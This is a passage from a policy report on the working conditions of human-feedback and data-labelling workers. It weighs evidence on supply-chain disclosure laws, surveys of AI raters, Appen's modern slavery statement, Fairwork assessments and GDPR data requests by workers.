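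Records would still miss unpaid time. Suppose a vendor pays $18 per logged hour, and a worker spends another 20 minutes reading instructions and waiting for tasks for each hour logged. The worker earns $13.50 an hour, but the payment records would show $18. To find this gap, the regulator would have to ask workers, and the law would have to override any non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from answering.

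A log also could not show whether the doctor registered to an account had done the rating or passed it to someone else, or whether a rater had changed an answer under pressure from a colleague. The regulator could ask independent experts to judge a sample of the same items and compare the results. This would expose careless work on questions with clear answers, but a mismatch on a disputed question might only mean that two competent people disagreed.

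All of this assumes the regulator can obtain the records. A vendor in Nairobi or Manila may have no legal obligation to a British or Australian regulator, so the law would have to require developers to secure access to vendors' records by contract and to keep their own copies.

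## Measured effects of disclosure laws on suppliers and workers

A regulator with full access to vendors' records might see raters' pay rise after a disclosure law took effect, but competition for specialists could have raised pay anyway. Researchers usually try to separate a law's effect from other causes with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in companies the law covers with the change in similar companies it does not cover.

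Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors check how many vendors pay workers for training time.

| Vendors that pay for training | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying covered developers | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Supplying other developers | 45% | 53% | +8 points |

Vendors covered by the law improved by 15 points, while the other vendors improved by 8 points without it, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect is 7 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the effect at 15. The difference-in-differences estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel in the years before the law.

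The method can also understate an effect. If a vendor starts paying trainees because one covered developer insists, it will probably pay all of them, including those who work for developers outside the law. The law then improves conditions in the comparison group too, which shrinks the measured difference. Developers often share vendors, so this could be a serious problem in a study of human feedback.

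### California's law and suppliers' human rights records

The most encouraging result comes from California's Act, which only requires large retailers and manufacturers to describe their efforts. Guoman She's *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022) compares companies the Act covers with companies it does not. The covered companies increased their checks on suppliers, and their suppliers' human rights performance improved. HKU Business School's *Power to the Stakeholders*, a summary from She's university, reports a 15% improvement and adds that suppliers broke labour laws less often. Boston College's *Mandatory nonfinancial disclosure increases supply chain transparency*, a research brief apparently about the same study, reports a sample of 1,500 companies between 2005 and 2016.

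The threat of fines cannot explain this, because the Act does not impose any. The effects were stronger for companies that campaign groups monitored and for those with more socially minded institutional investors. They were also stronger where suppliers operated in countries with a high risk of labour abuse, and where the Act did most to make companies' information comparable. The extra checking counts against the prediction that disclosure duties discourage buyers from checking their suppliers, although the Act requires companies to disclose their efforts rather than their findings.

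Suppliers' average performance can improve because suppliers reform or because buyers replace them. According to HKU Business School, some covered companies stopped buying from bad suppliers and some began buying from good ones. If a buyer has ten suppliers that score 60 out of 100 on average, and replaces one that scores 20 with one that scores 80, the average rises by 10%, to 66, without any change in anyone's working conditions. Workers at the dropped supplier may lose their jobs, or keep them under a less demanding buyer. Readers cannot tell from a single average of 15% how much of the improvement came from reform.

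Human rights performance also has no natural unit, so a percentage improvement has to come from an index. Commercial rating firms often build these indices partly from what companies publish about themselves. A supplier's rating could then rise because a customer asked it to write a human rights policy. Other firms count negative reports. RepRisk, one of the largest, searches more than 150,000 media and online sources for reports of environmental, social and governance problems. Its counts do not depend on what companies say about themselves, but they miss abuses that nobody reports, including any hidden by non-disclosure agreements.

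There is also little evidence on small suppliers, because detailed records of who supplies whom usually cover only listed companies, as Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains*. In human feedback work, such records might include GlobalLogic's parent, Hitachi, but would probably leave out the staffing firms.

Some covered companies responded by buying their suppliers. Yu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs and Vertical Integration*, found that California's Act raised the yearly chance that a company took over a business in its supply chain by 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 3%. Covered companies also used fewer suppliers and outsourced less production. Both Yu's paper and *Mandated Social Disclosure* found that investors reacted badly to the Act.

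Most of the covered companies in Yu's sample were headquartered in California, so a local takeover boom could have produced the same pattern. Yu found no matching rise in takeovers outside the supply chain, which makes that explanation less likely. A developer that reacted this way might put its raters on its own payroll. Those raters would at least know whom they worked for, but people at vendors the developer no longer needed could lose their income.

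### Conflict minerals and the companies that bought them

The main contrast with California is a US federal rule on minerals from central Africa. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have financed themselves partly by controlling mines and taxing trade. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore requires companies that report to the US financial regulator to find out whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products comes from Congo or its nine neighbours. If it might, they must investigate further and report what they did, but they may still buy the minerals. The first reports were due in May 2014.

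Investors and customers did not obviously punish companies for reporting a higher risk of funding the conflict. In *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, Maciá coded three years of filings and found that these companies had higher revenues and better stock returns than those reporting a lower risk. Their number did not fall over the three years. Maciá suggests that readers of the filings may have taken an uncomfortable admission as a sign of honesty or of a focus on profit. Large, successful electronics companies may also have been better at tracing their minerals.

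But companies with higher scores from the Responsible Sourcing Network, a campaign group that graded some companies on their investigations and commitments, also had higher revenues. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may both earn more and investigate better. Still, a buyer can use a score much more easily than a legal filing. *Shareholder value implications of supply chain ESG* (Lin, She and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that companies with fewer recorded incidents among their suppliers later had better profits and sales.

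Companies changed how they bought even though the stock market did not reward them for it. Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, traced much of this change to smelters, the plants that turn ore into metal. Once a smelter melts ore from several mines together, nobody can tell where the metal came from, so an industry scheme audits smelters and certifies those that use only conflict-free ore. After a smelter was certified, more companies bought from it, directly or through others. Companies whose reports were downloaded by more people were also more likely to move towards certified smelters.

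In 2014, 224 of the 1,328 companies that filed (17%) gave a list of smelters. By 2018, 46% did. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin report in *Supply Chain Due Diligence* that the filings eventually identified more than a thousand smelters and refiners worldwide, compared with about 180 known before. They estimate that once tracing systems were in place, compliance cost a company €30,000 to €70,000 a year on average. A developer could afford that, and a similar list of human feedback vendors would be worth having even if disclosure had no other effect.

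### When buyers leave

The easiest way for a company to avoid funding Congolese armed groups is to buy nothing from the region. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin report that the region's exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten fell by 76% after the law. Between a fifth and a quarter of that fall came from minerals being rerouted through countries with opaque rules, which then re-exported them. The estimate differs between their note and the working paper behind it, *No blood in my mobile* (2025).

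*The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock* (2025) estimates that foreign demand for Congolese minerals stopped responding to price, because certification mattered more than cost. Sellers at the remaining mines could not win customers by charging less, so they depended on the few buyers with the right paperwork. Relaxing the Dodd-Frank rule did not reverse this. Demand began responding to price again only after 2019, when a surge linked to the Chinese company Huawei forced buyers to diversify.

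Miners with no connection to armed groups lost customers too. In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), Parker, Foltz and Elsea estimated that the law more than doubled the probability of infant death in villages near the affected mines. They also found some evidence that mothers had cut back on health care for their babies. The Congolese government also suspended mining in the east for several months from September 2010, so American buyers were probably not the only cause of the harm.

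Researchers disagree more about violence. Baik and colleagues list three earlier studies which found that conflict in eastern Congo got worse after Congress passed the law in 2010. One of them, Bloem's *Good Intentions Gone Bad*, also compared all ten affected countries with others and found no evidence that conflict fell in the ten as a group.

Baik and colleagues instead measured the law's effects from the date companies had to start reporting. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and compared mining areas with other areas, inside and outside the ten countries, before and after that date. Conflicts in the affected mining areas fell by about 35% relative to the rest. The decline was larger in undemocratic countries, and rising mineral prices led to less fighting than they had before reporting began.

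The choice of starting point may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a mining area had 10 violent incidents a year before 2010 and 15 just after the law passed. A 35% fall from 15 would return the area to about 10, which is an improvement on the years just after 2010 but no lasting gain over the years before. Baik and colleagues cannot rule this out because their data start in 2010. They also could not reliably separate the four minerals from others in their Africa-wide map of large mines.

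For eastern Congo, they used a second map that did identify the mineral at each small mine. Conflict fell where tin, tantalum and tungsten were common, and there was weak evidence that it rose around gold, which is easier to smuggle. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, followed events in Congo through 2022 and also found uneven effects. They think armed groups increasingly fought over gold mines because gold is portable and hard to trace. Similarly, a law that required stricter reporting on human feedback from outsourcing firms but did not cover anonymous platforms could push work towards those platforms.

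### European laws and early exits

Some German companies cut ties with suppliers before Germany had a supply chain law. In June 2020 the newspaper Handelsblatt published a leaked plan to apply the future Supply Chain Act to companies with at least 500 employees. Koetter and colleagues compared the imports of 330 companies with 500 to 600 employees with those of 299 companies with 400 to 499. They called an import high-risk if RepRisk gave its industry in the country of origin a risk score of at least 50 out of 100.

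Over the next six months, the average value of a high-risk import fell by up to 23% at the larger companies relative to the smaller ones, mostly because the larger companies stopped buying certain products from certain countries altogether. The government later raised the law's threshold to 1,000 employees, so these companies seem to have dropped suppliers because of a law that never covered them.

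The pandemic disrupted trade in the same months, but it should have affected companies on both sides of the threshold similarly. Total high-risk imports did not fall significantly for the average company. They fell by about 19% among companies that used a Big Four accounting firm, though this estimate is less certain.

The risk scores described countries and industries rather than individual suppliers, so a careful factory in a risky country could lose its customer just like a negligent one. Koetter and colleagues also found that companies with fewer than 1,000 employees bought an average of €375,000 of high-risk imports a year, compared with €22 million for larger companies. A supplier is unlikely to rebuild its factory for a customer that spends so little, so small buyers might prefer to leave.

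*Data-based results on the effects of the German Supply Chain Act*, by Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan, reports that clothing imports from countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan fell by more than 20% after the Act took effect. But imports can fall for other reasons. In France, a customs study presented at CEPII, a research centre for international economics, found that companies covered by the duty of vigilance law were already reducing imports from high-risk countries before the law. They continued to do so afterwards, and the law had no measurable effect on where they bought.

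Other research on the French law mainly measures its effects on companies. *The French duty of vigilance law* (Reinsberg and Steinert, 2025) examined 11,504 French companies. AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, *Economic Success and Ethical Supply Chains Are Not Mutually Exclusive*, reports no lasting harm to profit or revenue. According to a summary by ESCP Business School, a working paper by Durach and Wang found that the number of suppliers stayed broadly stable and that companies became more efficient in the long run. These results weaken the argument that due diligence ruins companies, but they don't show whether factories improved.

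One 2022 analysis found signs that the French law improved companies' human rights ratings. *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs* revisits the question with ratings updated in 2025. Both share a weakness with the California evidence because they rely on a commercial database. Similar research on Australia's Act seems to be scarce, and the better source there is still the 2023 review, which found no hard evidence of change for people in slavery.

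Suppliers that lose business after a scandal can win it back by improving. Bisetti, She and Žaldokas, in *ESG Shocks in Global Supply Chains*, found that American companies cut imports by 11.1% after an environmental or social scandal at a foreign supplier. Suppliers that suffered larger cuts later had better ratings, and trade eventually resumed. A decent mine in Congo, by contrast, could do little about its location. *Migration of Global Supply Chains*, a conference paper on disclosure rules in several countries, reports a less hopeful result. After the rules were introduced, companies chose more new suppliers in countries with weak enforcement and little public information.

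### Publishing what inspectors find

Better Work, a programme led by the International Labour Organization, provides a rare example of publication that does not rely on self-reporting. Its assessors spend two days in a garment factory, check documents, and interview managers and workers. For years they shared the results with factories and the brands that bought from them. Between 2016 and 2018, Better Work began using a public website to publish some violations by named factories in Jordan, Vietnam, Indonesia, Haiti and Nicaragua.

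*Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* (Li, Kuruvilla and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,330 assessments of 1,841 factories from 2015 to early 2020 to compare the five countries with Bangladesh, where Better Work published nothing about individual factories, and Cambodia, which had a separate website. Compliance in the two groups had followed similar trends before publication began. The table shows the additional rise in compliance in the five countries after publication began, in percentage points, as estimated by two versions of difference-in-differences.

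| Labour standards | Number of standards | Simpler method | Method that better handles different start dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Unpublished, on the same issues | 57 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Unpublished, on other issues | 72 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

Together, these gains mean that factories met an average of four to seven more of the 153 standards. That is modest, but the average factory already met about nine in ten. Cambodia's own website may have made the gains look smaller, and they were larger when Li and colleagues counted Cambodia and Haiti as having published throughout.

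Factories improved at least as much on unpublished standards as on those published on the website. Li and colleagues conclude that publication led managers to improve compliance generally. They may be right, but better training or stricter local inspectors in the five countries could have produced the same pattern, if either had arrived at about the same time as the website.

Inspections can also miss abuses. Inspectors found no evidence of sexual harassment in more than 99% of assessments, in both groups of countries, but workers seem more likely to have not reported harassment to a visitor than to have experienced almost none. Even so, these figures are much better evidence than a company's description of its own conduct, because the factory does not decide what goes into them.

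Li and colleagues used RepRisk to count news reports about each factory. After the website opened, factories with more bad press improved more on the published standards but less on unrelated, unpublished ones. A manager with little money might install a fire alarm because journalists can read about it on the website, and put off improvements that aren't published there. Li and colleagues treat press coverage as local pressure, but RepRisk also collects international news, so the figures do not show how much the local press contributed.

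Factories supplying more open brands did not improve detectably more than others. The study measured openness with an index that grades fashion companies on what they publish about policies, suppliers and working conditions. The website did not name each factory's buyers, so campaigners would have had to match factories to brands themselves. Li and colleagues had buyers' names for only one year, and some were missing. The result still matters for human feedback because a modern slavery statement resembles the brand's disclosure far more than the inspector's report.

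### Which conditions human feedback work would meet

Outside attention seems to have mattered in California, the minerals trade and the garment factories. The largest developers are famous enough to attract it. Campaigners at SOMO already count these developers' vendors, and a journalist can put Google's name in a headline. Attention would be harder to sustain for a bank that buys a few thousand ratings for its chatbot, or for a vendor unknown outside the industry.

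The information also has to identify somebody who can fix the problem. Factory managers could act on a list of violations that named their factory. A similar website for human feedback could publish inspection findings for each vendor's offices and platforms. Fairwork's scores are perhaps the closest existing model. Inspectors could visit outsourcing offices fairly easily, but they could reach people rating answers at home only through platform records and private interviews.

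Certification might be practical, since one inspectorate could plausibly cover the 116 outsourcing firms that Fairwork's researchers counted. The minerals scheme worked through smelters for a similar reason: there were far fewer of them than mines. But the inspectorate would also have to cover crowd platforms, and a vendor's certificate would assure little if the vendor could pass work to uncertified subcontractors. Small firms in poor countries might also struggle to afford an audit, just as some miners without the right papers struggled to find a buyer.

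Large developers provide much of some vendors' revenue, so they have more influence over those vendors than a medium-sized German importer has over a foreign factory. But developers can also leave a vendor more easily than a clothing brand can leave a factory, because moving a sewing line means finding machines and shipping cloth, while a rating project can move to another country as soon as new workers have passed a test.

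Improvement also takes longer than many human feedback workers spend on a project. Better Work's assessors returned to many factories four or five times, and the minerals reports improved over several years. An annual inspection would probably have missed Katya's two days of work, and a vendor has little reason to fix a project that has already closed. Publishing each vendor's records over several years would address this better than publishing records for each project, especially if the records included how many projects ended early and what the workers received.

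These studies measured violence, trade, company results and compliance with labour rules. Their findings don't necessarily apply to the quality of ratings, because working conditions can improve without changing the quality of the work, as when a factory improves its fire exits but makes the same shirts.

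## What surveys, interviews and workplace assessments show about human feedback workers

No programme inspects human feedback vendors as regularly as Better Work inspects garment factories. Most of what outsiders know about the work comes from people who volunteered to describe it or from vendors that agreed to an assessment. A few workers have also used privacy law to obtain their own employment records.

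### An American survey of pay and unpaid time

Between April and July 2025, the campaign group TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) surveyed 160 people in the United States who help to build, test or maintain AI systems. They also interviewed 15 of the respondents for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. The two groups' report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, presents the results, which the union announced that September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

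Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. A worker at both medians would earn $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer. Independent contractors reported a median of $20.50 an hour, compared with $21 for full-time employees and $14.60 for part-time employees.

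These rates leave out a lot of unpaid time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for waiting. For someone with the median rate and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would cut real pay from $15 an hour to $11.76. Only 22 respondents had worked out their own pay this way, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

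More than half (53%) were not paid for the tests that decide who can join a project, and one worker with experience of Outlier said that people could pass and still get no work. Vendors did not pay 56% of independent contractors for training time, compared with 10% of full-time employees, so the contractors' hourly rate overstates what they earn per hour worked.

### Targets, distressing content and suspensions

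Of the 69% of respondents whose tasks came with an expected time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described being paid for five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A former Outlier worker said that someone trying to make an AI model misbehave could spend two hours on a task and earn nothing if they failed.

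Only 14% of respondents found the standards for keeping their job completely clear. The summary reports that 87% regularly got tasks they had not trained for, but this seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". A smaller but still high share, 46%, said it happened several times a week or more. These answers suggest that developers are buying some hurried or uninformed judgements, but can't show how many were wrong.

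Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most workers said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying also thought that opting out might leave no tasks to do. About 62% of respondents had no mental health support from their employer, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent on sensitive content.

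Thirty-one percent of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months, got what looked like a template email from support, and returned only because a manager intervened. Another respondent described a colleague whose account disappeared with nearly $1,000 in it and was restored two years later. Withholding money to stop people leaving could be a sign of forced labour, but nothing in this account suggests that the platform did so for that reason.

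Many respondents still valued the work because they could do it from home at hours that suited them. This mattered to people with caring duties or poor health, and 34% of respondents reported a disability. Some workers could not easily replace these jobs if a developer dropped their vendor.

### Who answers a survey like this

The union first tried TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on its own members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. According to its introduction, the results will support organisations trying to build worker power, which probably appealed more to workers with a grievance than to contented ones. If people who had been suspended were four times as likely to answer as everyone else, a true suspension rate of 10% would produce the 31% in the survey.

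The sample could also underrepresent workers with bad experiences. Some may have stayed silent because of a non-disclosure agreement, and people who had left the trade may never have seen the link.

Comparisons within the sample are more reliable than the totals, because the organisers recruited everyone in the same way. The gap in unpaid training between contractors and full-time employees is too wide to dismiss, even though it rests on roughly 30 contractors and fewer than 60 employees. The report has some inconsistencies, such as describing 31% as "nearly a quarter" and giving the share of contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another. It also prints no replies from the vendors it names. The report is good evidence that these practices exist at several vendors, but it can't reliably establish how common they are.

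Vendors that reply to accusations often avoid the details. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about alleged wage theft, the company responded but would not answer specific questions.

Payment by the task makes such disputes harder to settle. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, Colombia, works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task, according to the AFP article that Casilli reprinted. At 5 cents, she would have to finish 40 tasks to earn $2, which could take one hour or three, depending on the tasks and how long she waits for them. Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025) describes a global study in which only 4 of 16 platforms ensured the minimum wage, though the study covered online gig work in general.

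### How buyers' terms reach the worker

Silva's March 2026 study for SOMO helps explain where the pressure comes from. A large client provides much of a vendor's revenue, but it also keeps several vendors and can shop around for the best deal, according to a summary of the study in Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive*. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, also from Tech Policy Press, reports that the study counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. A vendor that insisted on longer deadlines could easily lose the work to a competitor.

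A rater at Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, told the American researchers that the man in charge of the Google rating projects had warned staff at a meeting that they would have no job unless they got their times down. He said this was because the company had not yet secured the project.

Neither the study nor Amazon's reply shows which company could afford to pay workers more. Suppose a rater earns $15 an hour. If the developer pays the vendor $30 for that hour, the vendor could probably raise wages itself, but if the developer pays $17, the developer would have to pay the vendor more first. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want vendors to tell workers the difference between the two amounts. Publishing both amounts would also help outsiders put pressure on the right company.

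### Appen's account of its own workers

Australian law already makes one large vendor, Appen, report on its workforce. Appen supplies four of the five developers in Silva's study, all except Google. In a modern slavery statement that its chief executive signed on 24 February 2026, the company covers a crowd of more than a million contractors in a few sentences and calls the risk "relatively low". The table compares the statement with Australia's compulsory criteria.

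| Criterion | What Appen provides | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting company | Appen Limited, on behalf of the group | Met |
| Structure, operations and supply chains | Countries with subsidiaries, a description of data labelling, the size of the crowd, a list of other purchases | Met, with little detail |
| Risks | Higher-risk offices in the Philippines, China, India and possibly Vietnam, but no specific risks for the crowd | Partly met |
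| Actions, including due diligence and remediation | Policies, training, contract terms, a whistleblower service and one possible case "addressed" | Partly met |
| Whether the actions work | A belief that the "initial foundation" is in place, without any measure | Barely met |
| Consultation within the group | Consultation of the leadership team | Met |
| Anything else relevant | Plans for the future | Met |

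The statement could pass on all seven topics if someone checked only that each one appeared. Its treatment of risk is weakest for contractors, who make up most of Appen's supply chain. It gives no breakdown of where they live, what they earn or what they complain about. Appen bases its low risk rating partly on secure facilities and a highly qualified workforce, but secure facilities do not protect someone labelling images at home. The company also cites a clause in its standard contract that requires contractors to comply with modern slavery laws, but the clause does not protect the contractors themselves.

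Appen reports that it "identified and addressed one instance of possible modern slavery". Reporting the case is more candid than leaving it out, but Appen does not say what happened to the people affected or what the company changed. It also does not give the country or the type of work, so readers cannot tell whether the case involved an office cleaner or a group of labellers.

They cannot be sure when it happened. Appen gives the reporting year as the one that ended on 31 December 2024, almost 14 months before the signature, though the Act allows only six. Appen does not explain the gap. It may have filed late, revised an earlier statement, or reused the previous year's text for 2025 and forgotten to change the date.

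Older statements contain much of the same wording but are about twice as long. Appen signed its statement for 2020 in June 2021 and the one for 2021 in August 2022.

| Topic | Statement for 2020 | Statement for 2021 | Statement signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | "Relatively low" | "Relatively low" | "Relatively low" |
| Cases found | None | None | One possible case |
| Pay for the crowd | Goal of paying above the minimum wage in every market | Same goal | "Fair pay", with no benchmark |
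| Whether agencies employ crowd workers | No | Usually not | No information |
| Supplier due diligence programme | Focus of the next year | Company "will look to develop" one | One of several "future initiatives" |

Appen's promised due diligence programme became vaguer over time. In 2021 it was the company's focus for the coming year, and nearly five years later it was still a future plan. Dinshaw and colleagues found similar unfulfilled commitments in other Australian statements. The minimum wage goal has also disappeared from the text, though it may remain in the separate code of ethics that Appen refers to.

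### Fairwork at Appen's Philippine site

Fairwork (2025) compared what Appen's managers say with what some of its workers report. It scores vendors out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A company can earn the second point in a category only if it has earned the first. Researchers read public documents, question managers and talk to workers. Outside reviewers then independently score an anonymised summary of the evidence. All the scorers agree on a provisional result, and the company can respond with further evidence. A missing point means Fairwork lacked sufficient proof, so the company may still have met the standard.

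Fairwork assessed Appen's office in Imus, near Manila, where about 1,400 employees labelled data and moderated content. It visited in November 2024, received 129 valid survey replies (about 9% of the workforce) and interviewed 14 workers. Appen scored 4 out of 10, with one point for paying the minimum wage, two for fair management, one for giving workers a collective voice, and none for conditions or contracts.

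Workers earned about 743 pesos ($12.73) a day including allowances, above the regional minimum of 560. The IBON Foundation, a Philippine research organisation, put the living wage at 1,146 pesos. Appen's managers argued that this figure should apply to a whole family. IBON advised Fairwork to apply it to each worker, because nobody could estimate how many people in each family had a job. The second point for pay depended on which approach Fairwork took, since two Appen wages would exceed IBON's figure but one covers about two-thirds of it. In the survey, 57% of workers worried about living costs most of the time or always.

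Some projects measured "tool time", the time workers spent submitting tasks. The software counted workers as idle after two minutes without activity, and on certain projects they needed eight hours of tool time to qualify for 30 minutes of paid breaks. One woman, who tagged thousands of images a day, told Fairwork that colleagues moved her mouse so that she could go to the toilet. Regulators who rely on vendors' logs should consider that workers under pressure may be recorded as active when they are away.

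When a client had too little work, Appen could put employees on "mandatory time off" without pay. Managers said this usually lasted no longer than a week, but one woman had sometimes gone months without work. Nearly half of the surveyed workers had been at Appen for three years or more, yet the company employed them project by project and did not offer them permanent contracts. Workers in their first year had no paid leave and reported working on their rest days to make up for sick days.

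Appen made 15 changes during the assessment. It dropped its monitoring software, stopped collecting data on union membership, and set up a monthly staff forum. It also gave content moderators more counselling and ten extra days of paid leave. Some of these changes cost money and probably made the job more bearable. None raised basic pay or gave workers longer contracts, although managers described permanent contracts and paid leave for new staff as near-term goals.

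The moderators' wellness programme began in November 2024, within the year that Appen's statement is supposed to cover, but Appen mentioned neither the programme nor the Fairwork assessment in the statement. Appen recycles its text, and this apparently leads it to omit good news as well as bad.

The score applies only to employees in Imus, who make up about one in 700 of Appen's reported workforce. It does not cover the freelance crowd, who do not receive the fixed monthly wage that earned Appen its point for pay. Fairwork rates the crowd platform separately, and the evidence it accepts there can be weaker. In its notes to *Appen (Cloudwork)*, Fairwork credits the company for acknowledging freedom of association in its modern slavery policy. In Imus, Fairwork wanted to see how Appen put such commitments into practice, and awarded the equivalent point after the company set up the forum.

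The workers in Imus also chose whether to take part. Managers emailed Fairwork's invitation to everyone and displayed it on notice boards, which may have reassured some people and put others off. Workers signed up through a separate web page without using their work email addresses, and Fairwork paid them for their time. Fairwork did not aim for a representative sample, but it could check what workers said against contracts, company policies and managers' answers, which is an advantage over the American survey.

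Improvements can fade after an assessment. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) recount in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* that Sama at first met none of Fairwork's standards, then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but dropped to 3 in the next assessment. Fairwork (2026) also recorded 15 changes at Tinkogroup, an Estonian vendor with a remote workforce mainly in Ukraine. Vendors that let researchers in are probably more willing to change than those that refuse, so if a law forced every vendor to accept inspections, inspectors might well find worse conditions and get fewer voluntary improvements.

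### Allegations from Kenya

Evidence about Appen's crowd workers is much harder to verify. In June 2025 the Australian broadcaster 7 News reported that data labellers in Nairobi said Appen had asked them to supply photographs of children for a few cents. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia* (2025) describes the story as modern slavery allegations and reprints parts of it with Appen's reply.

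Appen denied treating workers unfairly. It cited a minimum base rate of $2 an hour in Kenya, compared with a legal minimum of $0.73, and said it required informed consent for projects that use images. According to the broadcaster, the company could not explain how it guaranteed an hourly rate when it paid by the task, and did not clarify whether workers gave consent in writing or verbally.

If Appen expects a task to take three minutes and pays 10 cents for it, the nominal rate is $2 an hour. A worker who needs six minutes earns $1 an hour, and one who also spends half the time looking for tasks earns 50 cents an hour.

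Appen also denied locking a worker out for talking to the journalists. It listed the dates he had logged in, from September 2024 to 30 May 2025. The list has no entries between 25 March and 30 May, so it does not rule out a temporary lockout, but he may not have tried to log in during those weeks. An independent investigator with access to the account's full history could probably settle this quickly.

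Appen told the broadcaster that it worked with "delivery partners" in Kenya to make sure that workers received at least the minimum rate. In its modern slavery statement for 2020, it had said that no agency or other organisation employed its crowd workers. Appen does not discuss delivery partners in its February 2026 statement, so readers cannot learn how many contractors work through them or who checks what those partners pay.

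Appen did not discuss the Kenyan allegations in that statement either. If the reporting year was 2024, Appen had no obvious duty to discuss them, because the story came out in 2025. The omission is much harder to excuse if the year should have read 2025.

### Workers who asked for their own files

Some workers have used data protection law to obtain evidence that doesn't depend on their memory or on a vendor's cooperation with researchers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that workers in Africa can use this right if their employer has a legal presence in the EU or moves personal data into or out of it.

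Five former content moderators from Kenya and Nigeria, who are co-authors of the paper, tested the idea in Data4Mods, a project of the data rights organisation PersonalData.IO and the African Content Moderators Union. Between November 2024 and March 2025, three sent requests to Teleperformance, an outsourcing company headquartered in Paris, and two sent requests to Sama, which has an office in the Netherlands. Moderators judge posts on social networks rather than a chatbot's answers, but companies such as Sama sell both kinds of work.

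Teleperformance and Sama both first replied that Kenyan law applied, then sent at least some documents when the workers insisted. Teleperformance gave one worker a broken link and told all three to get their payslips from a system that two of them could no longer access. It also said it deletes appraisals, training records and attendance logs 12 or 20 months after a worker's account is deactivated, so workers who want these records have to request them before then. Sama sent much more, but one worker's files lacked payslips, a performance rating and a page of the non-disclosure agreement.

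Four of the five workers received a contract or appointment letter, and the two from Sama also received their non-disclosure agreements. The documents contained several surprises:

- Teleperformance had hired two people who moderated content as customer service representatives. One of them had expected only to translate text, so this may have been deceptive recruitment.
- Sama renewed one worker's contract for a year at a time, then for a single week, then for three months.
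- Basic pay at Teleperformance was 30,000 or 36,000 Kenyan shillings a month (the lower figure is about $230). Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify.
- Sama's non-disclosure agreements lasted for five years after a worker left, and covered information about employees. They could therefore stop people from discussing their own hours and tasks.

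The five cases are strong evidence that such terms exist, because the employers themselves supplied the documents, but they are too few to show how common the terms are. The method also takes a lot of effort. The workers had legal help and sent up to three follow-up requests, and Tighanimine and colleagues doubt that many people could overcome the obstacles alone. A law could reveal much of the same information with less effort by requiring vendors to give each worker a copy of the contract and non-disclosure agreement, and to publish the standard versions.

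Employers may also find it easier to refuse requests. The EU's highest court has ruled that an organisation can sometimes reject even a person's first request as "excessive", according to Baker McKenzie's *HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter* (2026). The law firm calls the person in that case a "GDPR Hopper", which suggests a very different situation from a worker asking for a contract, but a vendor could still try the same argument.

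A larger dispute over data requests began on 27 October 2026, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, the owner of Outlier. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Each complaint was filed on behalf of an individual worker, two with the regulator in Austria and one each with the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. They allege that Outlier tracks workers with advertising and analytics tools, repeatedly subjects them to biometric identity checks, and has not answered their requests for data (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and inaccurate and says it discloses its practices and obtains workers' consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

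The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, as reported by Reuters and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based group that supported the complaints, found that they could turn the resulting file into a video of an entire work session.

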